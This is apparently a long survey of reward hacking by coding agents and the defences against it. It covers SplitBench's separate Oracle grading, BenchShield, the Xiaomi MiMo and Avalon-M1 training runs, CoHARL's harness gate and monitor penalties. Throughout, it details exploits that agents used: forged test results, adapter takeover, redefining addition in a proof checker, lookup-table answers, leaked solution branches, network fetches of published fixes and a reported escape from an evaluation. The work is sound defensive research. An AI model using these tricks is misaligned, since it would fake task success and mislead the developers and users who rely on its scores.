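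Given these results, a judge may not work as well on an agent that has learned to hide its cheating. Verdicts on a public leaderboard also affect the people who submit agents. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* announced that an agent would judge every passing run. Submitters would be able to challenge its findings and test their runs with the same judge before uploading them.

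## SplitBench and the separation of running tests from judging them

Zeng and colleagues moved tests into a separate container, but the tests still checked the agent's code in the same place it ran. SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues presented in November 2026, runs the agent's code in one environment and uses a trusted program elsewhere to check whether the results are right. The expected answers never enter the environment where the code runs.

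The design applies privilege separation, the established security principle of giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Graders for programming competitions have long kept submissions apart from the trusted grading code, but they receive a single program from each contestant, while a coding agent hands over a modified environment. The strict evaluator that Hu and colleagues used also compared returned values, but only for short functions that take and return text, and SplitBench extends the method to whole software projects.

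### One test, from the workspace to the verdict

Houlamy and colleagues illustrate the process with a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. The agent must extend the interpreter for ABS, a small scripting language, so that slices accept a step. A slice selects part of a text, and a step of 2 keeps every second character, so `"abcdef"[::2]` must give `"ace"`. A step of −1 must reverse the text, and a step of 0 must produce an error. In the original benchmark, one test file contains these expressions, the expected results and the code that compares them. This file runs in the same environment as the agent's version of the interpreter.

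SplitBench first stops the agent and captures its work. It compares the files in the project folder with the originals and keeps those the agent changed, except for test files and compiled files. Edited tests, replaced system programs and running processes therefore never reach the evaluation. The capture runs in a container with no network connection and executes nothing from the workspace. SplitBench still checks the result, because the agent's files could have interfered with the capture.

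Next, SplitBench copies the changed files into a fresh instance of the task's original environment and builds the interpreter there. The trusted program, called the Oracle, then sends the test expressions to this environment without the expected results. The agent has already stopped, so it never sees the expressions. Its interpreter receives them but has no network connection through which to pass them on.

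A small program called the adapter runs each expression in the agent's interpreter and returns the output, such as the text "ace". The adapter does not hold the expected answers or check the output. The Oracle then compares the returned values with the expected ones. The ABS task has 12 original tests with 109 inputs, which SplitBench runs in four groups. Each group gets its own copy of the environment, which SplitBench destroys afterwards. The agent passes only if every group passes.

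Some tasks don't require running the agent's code. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The Oracle reads the file and compares the moves with the correct ones.

### Why a forged "passed" message has no effect

The adapter runs in an environment that the agent's code may control, so SplitBench doesn't trust it. If the agent's code takes over the adapter and returns a message that all tests passed, the attempt fails because the Oracle expects a value for each expression. To pass, the code would have to return "ace" for the first expression and the right value for each of the others. If the tests are good, the simplest way to do that is to implement slices correctly.

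SWE-bench lacks this protection because it bases its verdict on test output from a container that the agent's patch can change, as Wang and colleagues showed. SplitBench freezes the verdict without having to freeze the process that runs the tests.

The returned values could be an attack on the Oracle. SplitBench therefore accepts only data of limited size in a format fixed in advance, and runs the Oracle under time and memory limits. A flaw in one of the team's own conversions prompted the memory limit. That conversion's Oracle used a number from the agent's program to decide how much memory to reserve, so a very large number could have exhausted the machine's memory.

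A crash, a timeout or a malformed reply counts as a wrong answer. If the container software itself fails, the attempt is invalid and receives no verdict.

### Four goals and three assumptions

Houlamy and colleagues set four security goals. The first, mutual isolation, requires the agent and the grader to run in separate environments and the agent's work to pass between them through one defined channel. The second, verdict integrity, means only the grader can decide whether an attempt passes, even if the agent's code controls the environment where the tests run.

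Test case isolation, the third goal, prevents one test from affecting another. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must write a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python version and then the compiled C version in the same environment, so the Python version can replace the compiled C version with a program that prints the expected answer. SplitBench runs the two versions in separate environments.

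The fourth goal is access control. Each task has a list of websites the agent may reach, and a proxy blocks all others. Requests to the language model go through a separate relay, which adds the login credentials so that the agent never holds them. By default, the relay also blocks the model provider's web search, which would bypass the proxy.

Houlamy and colleagues assume that containers enforce the boundaries the operator sets, that the benchmark's original tests are sound, and that SplitBench's own components work correctly. They count a successful attack on one of those components as a flaw in SplitBench. Where the original tests use random inputs, the Oracle generates them from a secret seed, so an agent that has read the grading code still cannot predict them.

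### Converting two existing benchmarks

Converting a task means splitting its tests into inputs, an adapter and an Oracle, which takes considerable work by hand. Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 do it. One agent wrote each conversion and a second reviewed it by looking for ways to break it, and they repeated this until the reviewer approved. The reviewer found problems in 173 of the 180 completed conversions, including security problems in 67.

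SplitBench attempted to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. Conversion succeeded for 112 of 113 DeepSWE tasks and 68 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. At public prices, the total cost was about $3,000, with a median of about $10 per task and a mean closer to $17. These costs exclude the agents that coordinated the work and later changes to the conversion rules.

Fourteen of the 22 failures came from the design of SplitBench. Five tasks needed special privileges or system folders, four set a speed target, three required the agent to leave a process running, and two had no clear set of folders for the agent's work. The other eight failed for practical reasons, such as their size.

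Before accepting a conversion, the team tested it with four kinds of submission. The benchmark's own solution had to pass both the original grader and SplitBench, and an unchanged project had to fail both. Plausible but wrong solutions had to receive the same verdict from both graders. SplitBench also had to reject an attack on the grading.

The converting agents wrote 429 such attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them (54%) and SplitBench accepted none. The zero is weak evidence about unknown attacks, because the team admitted only conversions that rejected the attacks written for them. The 54% is more informative, since it measures how often the original graders accepted attacks that a language model wrote while converting the task. One of these attacks, on a task to repair a security flaw, deleted the file that contained the flaw.

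To check that SplitBench still graded ordinary work as the original benchmarks did, the team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks under both systems. The team then also ran each attempt through the other grader. The two graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 attempts (98.7%).

The 18 disagreements were on eight tasks. In five, the tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. In twelve, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that did not compile, which affected only the original grader. The last involved a program whose result depended on timing.

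The agreement figure is slightly inflated because it omits seven attempts that SplitBench could not grade. The converted versions of those tasks wrongly rejected files containing symbolic links (pointers to other files). Counting these attempts as disagreements lowers the agreement to 98.2%. The comparison also leaves out five tasks whose original tests check something a copy of the files does not preserve, such as a running server.

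Converted tasks were about as hard as the originals. Over two runs, the two agents together passed 525 attempts (73%) under the original graders and 517 (72%) under SplitBench. Agents also worked for about the same time, with Sonnet's median attempt taking 152 seconds in the original setting and 157 under SplitBench. If these times cover only the agent's work, they leave out the time needed to start a fresh environment for each group of tests, which would matter to a developer grading many thousands of attempts.

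### Attackers that could read the grading code

In a harder test, Claude Opus 5.5 acted as an attacker. Its prompt described an authorised test in which it had to pass without solving the task, and a genuine solution would count as a failed attack. It made one attempt per task at each of two levels of knowledge. With limited knowledge, it had the task and a description of SplitBench. With full knowledge, it also had the adapter and the Oracle's code, but not the hidden data.

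| | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with public answers only | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

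The two rejection rates are hard to compare because the model's safeguards stopped some attempts. With full knowledge, the attacker passed 42 of the 180 tasks and its safeguards stopped 12 attempts, so its success rate without them would have been between 23% and 30%. With limited knowledge, the range is much wider, from 12% to 35%. The attacker may also have given up in some of the rejected attempts, since the prompt told it to stop if it found no way to cheat.

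The prompt also barred the agent from escaping its container, attacking the relay, the proxy or the host machine, sending data to outside services, or raising its own privileges. Houlamy and colleagues added these limits because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. They separately reviewed the relay and proxy code and the container settings, but the campaign provides no evidence about how well these parts resist attack. Even for the permitted attacks, zero successes through a flaw in 168 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, by the Wilson formula used earlier.

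Most of the passes came from weak tests that SplitBench had copied from the original benchmarks. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens (pieces of text) in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. Across both levels, the original graders accepted 40 of the 47 weak-test passes and rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack.

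The attacker exploited these weaknesses in 29 of Terminal-Bench's 68 converted tasks (43%) but in only 5 of DeepSWE's 112 (4%), so the overall rejection rate of 75% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. In a Terminal-Bench task that required a mathematical proof, the attacks switched off a check in the proof software or changed the meaning of addition so that the statement became trivial. The proof-checker case described at the start involved a similar attack, and separating the answers from the agent's code does not prevent attacks of this kind.

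Across both levels, twelve passes relied only on public answers that the attacker remembered or found online. Two more came from conversion errors. In a task to set up a Python package server, the conversion did not grade the agent's server. In the chess task, the attacker with full knowledge read the expected answer in a comment in the Oracle's code. The reviewing agents had missed both errors. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person check each conversion unless the developers run a similar attack campaign.

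The three faked implementations show a limit of the design. The adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, which gives that code a chance to take over. In one task, the agent had to add rolling statistics, such as moving averages, to a data library. Its code instead passed the adapter's requests to another library that already had these functions. In the second, the agent had to make a library reject certain unsafe inputs. It left the library unchanged and replaced part of the adapter with code that reported a rejection whenever such an input appeared.

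The third faked implementation wrote the adapter's reply itself. The expected results were outcomes like an error or a blocked call, which the attacker could work out from the task and the Oracle's code without any hidden data. The claim in the paper's abstract that code in control of the test environment "cannot forge a pass" therefore holds only when the right values are hard to produce without doing the task. Many varied outputs, like those in the ABS task, give more protection than a few predictable errors.

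A faked implementation is also hard to distinguish from a weak test. Two of the DeepSWE attacks in the weak-test group sent programs that used the new feature to an existing Go compiler, much as the data-library attack used another library, but the data-library attack also had to take over the adapter. In both cases the Oracle received correct values and could not detect what had produced them.

The original graders rejected all three faked implementations, but only because the attacker had written them for SplitBench's adapter. In a smaller campaign against the original graders, the attacker completed 96 of 360 attempts because its own safeguards intervened in the rest. It passed 71 of the 96 without solving the task. When the team graded the same files again with SplitBench, it rejected 55 of the 71.

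### Other ways to protect or check the evaluator

BenchShield, built by Zheng and colleagues, instead leaves the evaluator in place and adds two kinds of check. Before a run, it analyses the task's files for ways an agent could affect its score. During the run, it records events such as file transfers and the source of the reward to tell whether the agent used any of them.

Zheng and colleagues group possible failures into seven kinds. The first four concern what the agent can see, what it can change, which files reach the evaluator and where the reported score comes from. They studied 178 sets of task files with known exploits to see which common protections would have removed the exploits. Running the tests in a separate environment removed between 82% and 95% of the exposure to these four kinds of failure. Giving the agent an account without special privileges roughly halved exposure to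 the first two. Blocking the network removed only 2% of the exposure, because most exploits in this collection were local. That result would not hold for the SWE-bench family, where agents often found fixes online.

No form of isolation helped with two of the seven kinds. One is fail-open handling, where the evaluator treats a crash or a missing result as a pass. This caused the original grader's five errors in the SplitBench comparison. SplitBench prevents it with a grading rule that counts every crash or missing result inside the test environment as a failure. The other is semantic adequacy, meaning whether the tests measure what the task intended. The weak tests in the attack campaign are of this kind, and SplitBench does not try to repair them.

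BenchShield can add evidence about how an agent reached a correct result. SplitBench does not use such evidence in its verdict. In a test with 60 cheating runs, BenchShield identified 50 and left eight undecided. In the other two, it missed the cheating but reported that the tasks were vulnerable. It approved none of the 60 as clean. Of 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks, it wrongly flagged three as cheating and left ten undecided. Its reported accuracy of 96% leaves out undecided runs. If those count as errors, its accuracy is 84% (121 of 144 runs).

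A detector given only the transcript and the result reached 36%. BenchShield's full check cost between $5 and $10 per run, mostly for the language models that interpret the evidence. The rule-based part needs no model and took less than two minutes.

Such evidence could expose the faked implementations, whose code appears in both the transcript and the captured files. Houlamy and colleagues think a person should decide what to do with these findings. They advise against changing the verdict automatically, because the agent writes its own transcript and could mislead a monitor.

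The closest existing tool to SplitBench comes from Harbor (2026), the team whose task framework Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE both use. In May 2026, Harbor began letting developers run tests in a separate container from the agent's. Developers must list the files to copy into it, and running processes are not transferred. According to Harbor's documentation, its Rewardkit package applies a task's scoring criteria to the workspace and writes the reward to a file.

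The Rewardkit Worker, which Harbor's developers proposed in October 2026, runs the agent's code under a restricted user account in the test container. According to Houlamy and colleagues, it follows the same principle as SplitBench, that submitted code should not report its own result. But the expected answers stay in the container with that code, so only file permissions and the operating system protect them. Each task's author also decides whether to use the Worker and which results to trust. All of a task's tests share one container, so one test can still affect another. The Worker requires fewer changes from developers than SplitBench, but protects the answers less strictly.

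*Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides evidence about ordinary agents rather than determined attackers. Its hardened setting combines four measures: a grader outside the agent's environment with protected files and strict formats, limited file access, checks on intermediate steps, and random changes to intermediate outputs.

| Setting | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5% |
| Random intermediate outputs only | 5.2% |
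| Step checks only | 4.4% |
| Limited file access only | 4.1% |
| Protected grader only | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The share of tasks that agents completed hardly changed, going from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% after. Together, the measures worked slightly better than their separate effects would suggest. If each had removed its share of exploits independently, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit.

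The 0.8% cannot be compared with the attacker's 25% success rate in the SplitBench campaign, because the agents in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* were not instructed to cheat and a run counted as an exploit even if the cheating did not affect the score. Part of the drop also came from removing things to exploit, such as files with precomputed answers. Exploit rates also rose when the tasks became harder but offered the same shortcuts, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

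### Regression tests, unsupported tasks and isolation

SplitBench makes an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. A DeepSWE task can have thousands of them, and converting each one would take a lot of work. So in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, the Oracle accepts the results that the original test program reports. An agent's code can forge these results, as it could in the original benchmark.

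An agent can't pass by forgery alone, because the Oracle still checks the new feature by comparing values. But an agent could add the feature, break something else and hide the damage. For these tasks, SplitBench protects the equivalent of SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests but not of its pass-to-pass tests.

SplitBench cannot judge speed, because the agent's code controls the environment where a timer would run. This would exclude KernelBench, whose score is a speedup. SplitBench also cannot grade a running service, a task that needs the network during testing, or a task that depends on who owns a file. Terminal-Bench lost nearly a quarter of its tasks, and such exclusions make the remaining tasks less representative of what coding agents do.

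The proxy can limit which sites an agent reaches, but not what it does on a permitted site. An agent could look up a published solution there or store data for a later run. Checking each request would prevent some of this misuse, but the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that none of the frameworks they compared, including their own, fully prevents it.

The final limit is that SplitBench depends on its container to enforce the boundaries it adds. Agents can escape an evaluation, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SplitBench currently uses Docker, whose containers share the host machine's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could defeat every boundary at once. Developers could replace Docker with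 small virtual machines without changing the rest of the design. Stronger isolation alone would not have stopped most of the known attacks on graders, because they used access that the benchmark had granted, much of which SplitBench removes.

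## Defences in large reinforcement learning runs

An exploit that an agent uses once in a hundred attempts hardly changes its benchmark score. But reinforcement learning rewards the exploit each time it works, which can lead the agent to use it in most attempts. Developers therefore have to find exploits while they are still rare, across thousands of tasks at once.

### How a rare exploit spreads

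*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the LLM-Core team at the electronics company Xiaomi, describes the training of two models with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters, mostly on coding tasks. At each step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts in all. In the basic form of the method, each attempt has an advantage of

reward − average reward of the 16 attempts.

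The algorithm makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the software discards the group. But if one attempt passes by using an exploit, its advantage is 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.06. If the model cannot yet solve the task honestly, training on the group then reinforces only the exploit. In a run of this size, an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear two or three times per step.

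A constructed example shows how quickly an exploit can spread. Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time, an exploit always passes, and the agent initially uses the exploit in 1% of its attempts. Each update multiplies each approach's share by one plus its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The factor is 2 for the exploit and 1.2 for honest work, so the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.67, with every update.

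| Updates | Attempts that use the exploit | Reported pass rate | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 11% | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 63% | 70% | 7% |
| 15 | 96% | 96% | 1% |

A developer who watched only the reported pass rate would think the run was going very well. The example assumes that the agent's honest skill doesn't improve. If it did, the exploit would spread more slowly. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the exploit would need about 90 updates to reach half of all attempts, instead of nine. Exploits therefore spread fastest on tasks where honest attempts rarely pass, which are the tasks where the agent has most to learn.

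By the same arithmetic, the exploit becomes rarer once it earns no reward. Its factor drops to 1, and its share falls from 1% to about 0.16% after ten updates. Blocking an exploit during training therefore gradually makes the agent less likely to try it, whereas blocking it on a benchmark only stops it from working.

Real runs have shown similar growth. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early pilot with an 8-billion-parameter model whose reward combined test results with a judge's verdict. The share of fabricated completions rose from 31% to 78% within ten steps. In the Arctic-SWE run where later repository history was left in place, searches beyond the starting commit spread to nearly every attempt.

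### Rewarding the patch, not the workspace

In *One to More, More to One*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained separate coding models for three categories of repair task and then combined them into one. They define the patch as the difference between the project before and after the agent's work. The reward is 1 if the patch applies and passes both the fail-to-pass and the pass-to-pass tests, and 0 otherwise.

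Under this definition, nothing else the agent leaves in its environment should count. The most direct way to enforce this is to apply the patch in an environment the agent has never accessed. The steps below are a general design based on the kinds of separation that worked in SplitBench and in the hacker-fixer experiments.

| Step | Route it closes |
|---|---|
| Extract only the changes to source files | Weakened tests and altered test settings stay behind |
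| Discard the environment the agent used | Running processes, replaced programs and forged reward files disappear |
| Apply the patch in a fresh copy of the project | The tests run with the developers' tools and libraries |
| Add the hidden tests only at this point | The agent could not read them while it worked |
| Run the tests for the bug and for existing features | A patch that fixes one thing and breaks another earns nothing |

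As in SWE-bench, the agent's code could still forge the test output in the last step. The pipeline also accepts copied fixes, so it needs restrictions on what the agent can find while it works.

Zhao and colleagues also record environment failures, timeouts and invalid patches as separate outcomes in their audits. Otherwise, an agent that did good work in a broken container would look like one that failed, and in training it would receive zero reward for behaviour the developer wants.

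### How Xiaomi screened its environments

In early experiments, Xiaomi's team saw that agents tended to hack the reward, mostly by retrieving a published fix. The team addressed this before, during and after preparing the environments.

Before reinforcement learning began, they turned some of these cases into training examples. In each, the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, rewrites the turn where it went wrong and continues with actions based on the task. The original mistake remains recognisable, so the model learns the correction as well as the right behaviour. The team reports that these examples improved the model's alignment but does not say by how much. Even a modest effect could be worthwhile because, by the arithmetic above, an exploit that starts out rarer takes longer to spread.

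The team then cleaned the environments by removing later commits, build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal the solution, and by clearing caches outside the project folder. They kept the libraries each project needed to build offline, cut off network access to published fixes and told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions.

They also looked for tests that rewarded the wrong work. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent judged each patch and compared its judgement with the reward. A rewarded patch that the auditor considered wrong pointed to weak tests, and a rejected patch that it considered right pointed to tests that were too strict or to a fault in the run. For tasks with a reference patch, the test results without the patch and the results with it each had to stay the same over eight reruns.

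Next, an attacking agent searched the cleaned environments for weaknesses, starting from the exploits seen in early experiments. It found many that the team had not observed in training and that their clean-up did not cover. The team repaired the environments and ran the agent again, repeating this until it found no successful exploit in any of them.

As in the hacker-fixer loop, the stopping point shows only that one attacker could find no more exploits. Xiaomi's team acknowledges that a model improving during training may later find exploits that the attacker could not. They therefore audited the agents' transcripts throughout the run and used the findings to repair the environments further.

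For most coding tasks, a grading agent also compared the attempts in each group. When it confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or external answer, the software set that attempt's reward to zero before computing the advantages. Suppose four of 16 attempts pass and one of the four copied its answer. The correction lowers the copied attempt's advantage from 0.75 to −0.19, the same as any failed attempt's, and raises that of the other three from 0.75 to 0.81.

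In Xiaomi's own measurements, its grader confirmed hacks in less than 2% of attempts throughout training for both models. Two per cent of a step would still be about 500 attempts. The figure also excludes hacks the grader missed, which matter more here than caught ones because they keep their reward. In the constructed example, the grader would have to catch more than 80% of exploits to stop them from spreading, because at any lower rate they earn a higher average reward than honest work.

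The grader also ranked passing patches by quality and shifted credit towards the better ones, which the tests could not do. In a comparison limited to coding tasks, models trained without the grader increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed checks on input or changed settings to suit the evaluation. Such code can pass hidden tests because it is permissive enough to satisfy almost any of them. With the grader, patches tended to be smaller and to stay within the task. The team describes these differences but does not count them. Grading took 12.7% of the compute used to train the larger model.

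### Repairs during the Avalon-M1 run

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did more of their defensive work during the run itself. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a group of up to nine agents that share a workspace and a reward. The run used 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own grading code. They had audited the environments beforehand, but they write that "the real test came during training".

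Every one to three days, they reviewed the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. They searched for commands that read grading files or reached beyond the starting commit, and for feedback that contained parts of the answer. They also looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, which often means a fixed answer earns that score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted program and checked what it did.

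Over the run, they merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Many of these had nothing to do with cheating.

| Problem | Repositories with at least one fix |
|---|---|
| Answers or hidden test names in feedback | 60 |
| Crashes and limits that ended sessions | 49 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 |
| Fixed answers that earned much of the score | 16 |
| Programs that handed the work to an existing tool | 15 |
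| Solutions left in files, history or on the network | 14 |
| Badly designed rewards | 11 |
| Tables of stored outputs | 2 |

The rows overlap, and the table leaves out several kinds of technical fault. In the largest group, the answer appeared in a score report or an error message, so the agents needed no ingenuity to find it. In the public collection SWE-rebench V2, each failed submission returned the name and result of each hidden test. The repaired version reports only the score, the counts and whether the work was correct.

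Other public training sets leaked the solution through stored code. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included each project's full history, which contained the later fix. SWE-smith inserted its bugs as uncommitted changes, so the committed version of the project was still correct. Training on these sets without repairing them would reward an agent for looking in the history. Gui suspected this had happened with frontier models.

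These counts are the developers' own. Zarov and colleagues are at General Reasoning, which runs the platform that served the environments and plans to publish repaired versions of the public sets. They did not train a second model without the repairs, so the effect of the 305 fixes on the finished model is unknown. Many problems first showed up in the agents' behaviour, so some exploited rewards may have shaped the model before anyone removed them.

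### Blocked agents turn to the network

After the researchers removed the later history from OpenSWE, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. Their average reward was 0.58, compared with 0.05 in the other 42 sessions. Those 24 sessions therefore earned

(24 × 0.58) / (24 × 0.58 + 42 × 0.05) = 87%

of all the reward in the sample. Closing the first leak had left a training signal that came mostly from the second. In SWE-rebench V2, network fetches accounted for 11 of 19 perfect rewards.

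The researchers could not disconnect every task from the internet, since some need to download libraries or models. Their proxy, unlike the one in SplitBench, inspects each request inside the encrypted connection and can allow one address on a site while refusing another. The environment installs what it needs under loose rules, then switches to stricter ones before the agent's first command. The switch also closes every connection opened under the old rules.

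Someone still has to write the rules for each task. When the project under repair is written in Go, the public package service can deliver any later version of it, and copies under other names contain the same versions. The rules have to exclude all of these before they allow other Go packages.

### Trusting nothing inside the sandbox

The Avalon agents had administrative rights in their sandbox and could rewrite almost any file in it, including the compiler and system libraries. Zarov and colleagues keep the reference answers on a separate server and copy hidden tests into the sandbox only for grading. Their design keeps the environment the agent used and checks it for tampering, unlike a patch-replay pipeline.

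Before the agent starts, the server records when each tool and graded input last changed. It compares the files with this record before grading and again before giving credit. The agent can alter a file's displayed modification date, but not a second timestamp that the system keeps. However, the server gets this file information from programs inside the sandbox, so an agent that replaced several of them in a coordinated way could hide its changes. The researchers have not seen this happen, and their record of every command, which is kept outside the sandbox, would show the attempt.

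They decided that grading in a separate sandbox was not enough alone, because a sandbox limits what a program does but not what it contains. Their environments include tasks to build a large program from scratch in a given language. In one, a supposed Rust version of the database server Redis started a server written in Python. In another, a C compiler passed its work to GCC. A fresh copy of the environment would still have run a program with a ready-made solution inside it.

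The Redis case also exposed a defence that had never worked. The grader was meant to run the program in a restricted environment, but the environment failed to start and the grader ran the program with full privileges instead. The researchers now check the source code and the build instead of relying on that environment. For Rust, they forbid language features that would bypass the other checks, reject programs that can start other programs, and allow only approved libraries. Each language needs its own version of these rules, and some legitimate builds failed them. Fixes for 23 repositories dealt with such false alarms or with results that the grader had hidden.

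### Rewards for doing almost nothing

Some environments gave high scores to programs that ignored their input. In a task to write a WebAssembly interpreter, most of the test cases expected an error, so a program that printed an error for every input scored 28.74, or 75% of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score. No agent had tampered with anything or seen a hidden answer.

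Suppose 93% of the cases are invalid inputs that a program should reject, as in the visible compilation tests of a graphics task in the same run. A program that rejects everything is right 93% of the time. Zarov and colleagues correct for this with Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1.

Rejecting everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, flipping a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a perfect program scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. One cryptography environment instead multiplied the two shares, which gives 0 for a constant answer but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a coin flip. In a simulation, random guessing on that environment would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine program.

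Stored answers were rarer but led to even higher scores. One agent used GCC, which the task needed for other purposes, to compute the outputs of the public test programs and stored them in a table, much as the lookup-table compiler in *SpecBench* did. The environment already tested submissions on altered copies of these programs, but the copies differed only in names and spacing, which the agent's table ignored. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best legitimate compiler. After the researchers also varied how the programs expressed the same calculation, the table failed on 98.6% of them. They consider generating new programs for each submission the only complete fix.

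Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model in training is the most thorough test of an evaluator. The cases support them, since code reviewers had not anticipated several of these exploits. If a developer checks an evaluator only once, the agent in training will probably find exploits that the check missed.

### Reference solutions in the published MiMo tasks

Xiaomi published part of its training environments, including about 3,000 coding tasks. Using this release, Zarov and colleagues found that the agent's sandbox contained the finished implementation, on the project's main branch, in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks (19%).

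This is one of the few outside checks on any developer's screening, and its result is hard to reconcile with the procedure *MiMo-V2.6* describes. The clean-up for every task included removing later commits and the branches that lead to them, and a leftover main branch is among the first places an attacking agent would look. If these tasks went through the whole procedure and reached Zarov and colleagues unchanged, the search for exploits missed an obvious one in nearly a fifth of them.

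The finding does not show that the MiMo models themselves trained on leaked solutions. *MiMo-V2.6* describes the screening for Xiaomi's own training run, but describes the published sets by their size and type of grading, so the published tasks may have skipped some of the screening. The branches may also have come back when someone packaged the tasks for release or adapted them to another platform. Comparing the published repositories with the copies used in the original run would settle the question.

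Anyone who trains on the published set has the problem in either case. Xiaomi's team used it to train a 9-billion-parameter model, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 61.1% to 66.2%. If the branches were present in that run, the model may have earned some of its training reward by reading them.

### When another model rewrites the harness

In *CoHARL*, reinforcement learning trains the coding model while a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the harness that runs it, including the prompt, the tools and the main loop. The second model reads records of successful and failed attempts and proposes new versions of the harness, several of which stay in use at once. The combination solved 27.6% of 110 new repair tasks, compared with 20.3% for reinforcement learning with a fixed harness.

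This arrangement could leak the hidden tests in a way that none of the defences so far covers. The harness controls what the agent sees, so a rewritten version could show it the tests without the agent doing anything wrong. Chen and colleagues switched off access to the tests in the first version of the harness and added a gate that rejects any proposal to restore that access. The model that proposes changes to the harness also cannot edit the training software.

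In a separate search with the coding model held fixed, the gate rejected all six proposals made over six rounds because each was an attempt to restore access to the hidden tests, so the search produced no new harness. In the main run, the researchers inspected the code of the five harnesses the gate had admitted and found no access to the hidden tests.

They caution that their inspection does not rule out other ways for information to reach the agent, and that six rejections do not give a general success rate for such attacks or show that both safeguards are necessary. The result also does not measure how often the gate rejects harmless code, and a gate that recognises open attempts may miss a disguised one. A search for better results was enough to produce the proposals without training the proposing model, whose weights never changed.

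The reward in the main run had a softer weakness, of the kind that Zarov and colleagues look for by scoring trivial programs. Before a deduction for very long attempts, it was

1.5 × (0.9 × share of fail-to-pass tests passed + 0.1 × share of pass-to-pass tests passed)

plus up to 0.175 for good form in attempts that the agent submitted. Good form meant one command per turn, a search before the first edit and a test command after it. An agent that made a harmless edit would still pass all the pass-to-pass tests and earn 0.15. With full marks for form it would receive 0.325, or 19% of the maximum, without fixing anything. On tasks that no attempt solves, such differences in form could decide which attempts the algorithm reinforces. The final evaluation avoided the problem by counting only tasks where every required test passed.

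## Monitors and penalties in a training environment with a known hole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how well a monitor works when a hole stays open. They left one known hole in a coding environment, trained a small model there, and compared ways of acting on a monitor's verdict. The Xiaomi and General Reasoning runs do not show how well a monitor works in this situation, because both teams repaired holes as they found them.

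### The environment and its reward

The model is Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It answers each programming problem in a single reply, with no tools and no written reasoning, so it is much simpler than the coding agents in the earlier cases. The 992 training problems are of medium or hard difficulty, and the model starts with a success rate of about 20% on them. Each run lasts 400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. The reward is

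3.0 if the code passes every test + 0.5 if the code compiles.

The hole is that the evaluator runs the submitted code alongside its own test function and lets the submission replace that function. A submission that does so can pass without solving the problem and receive a reward of 3.5, the same as a correct solution. Wong and colleagues did not prompt the model to cheat or train it to beforehand. Without a monitor, it still learned to cheat in all ten runs, which differed only in their random seed and therefore in the order of the problems.

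A run counts as cheating if cheats outnumber correct solutions, or if the model's success rate falls below half its starting level. The researchers measure honest performance by closing the hole and testing the trained model on 238 other problems.

### Two monitors and three interventions

One monitor is a language model judge, Qwen3 235B, which reads the problem and the answer and scores the answer for reward hacking from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe reward hacking in general but not this hole. On labelled answers collected before the monitored runs, it flagged 67% of cheats and 3.5% of other answers.

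The other monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while writing an answer). Wong and colleagues trained the probe on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. It flagged 51% of cheats and 9.6% of other answers.

They then acted on the verdicts in three ways. A fixed penalty subtracts 3.0 from the reward of every flagged attempt. A progressive penalty grows with the monitor's score, so even mildly suspicious attempts lose some reward. Screening leaves flagged attempts out of the update, so the algorithm neither reinforces nor discourages them.

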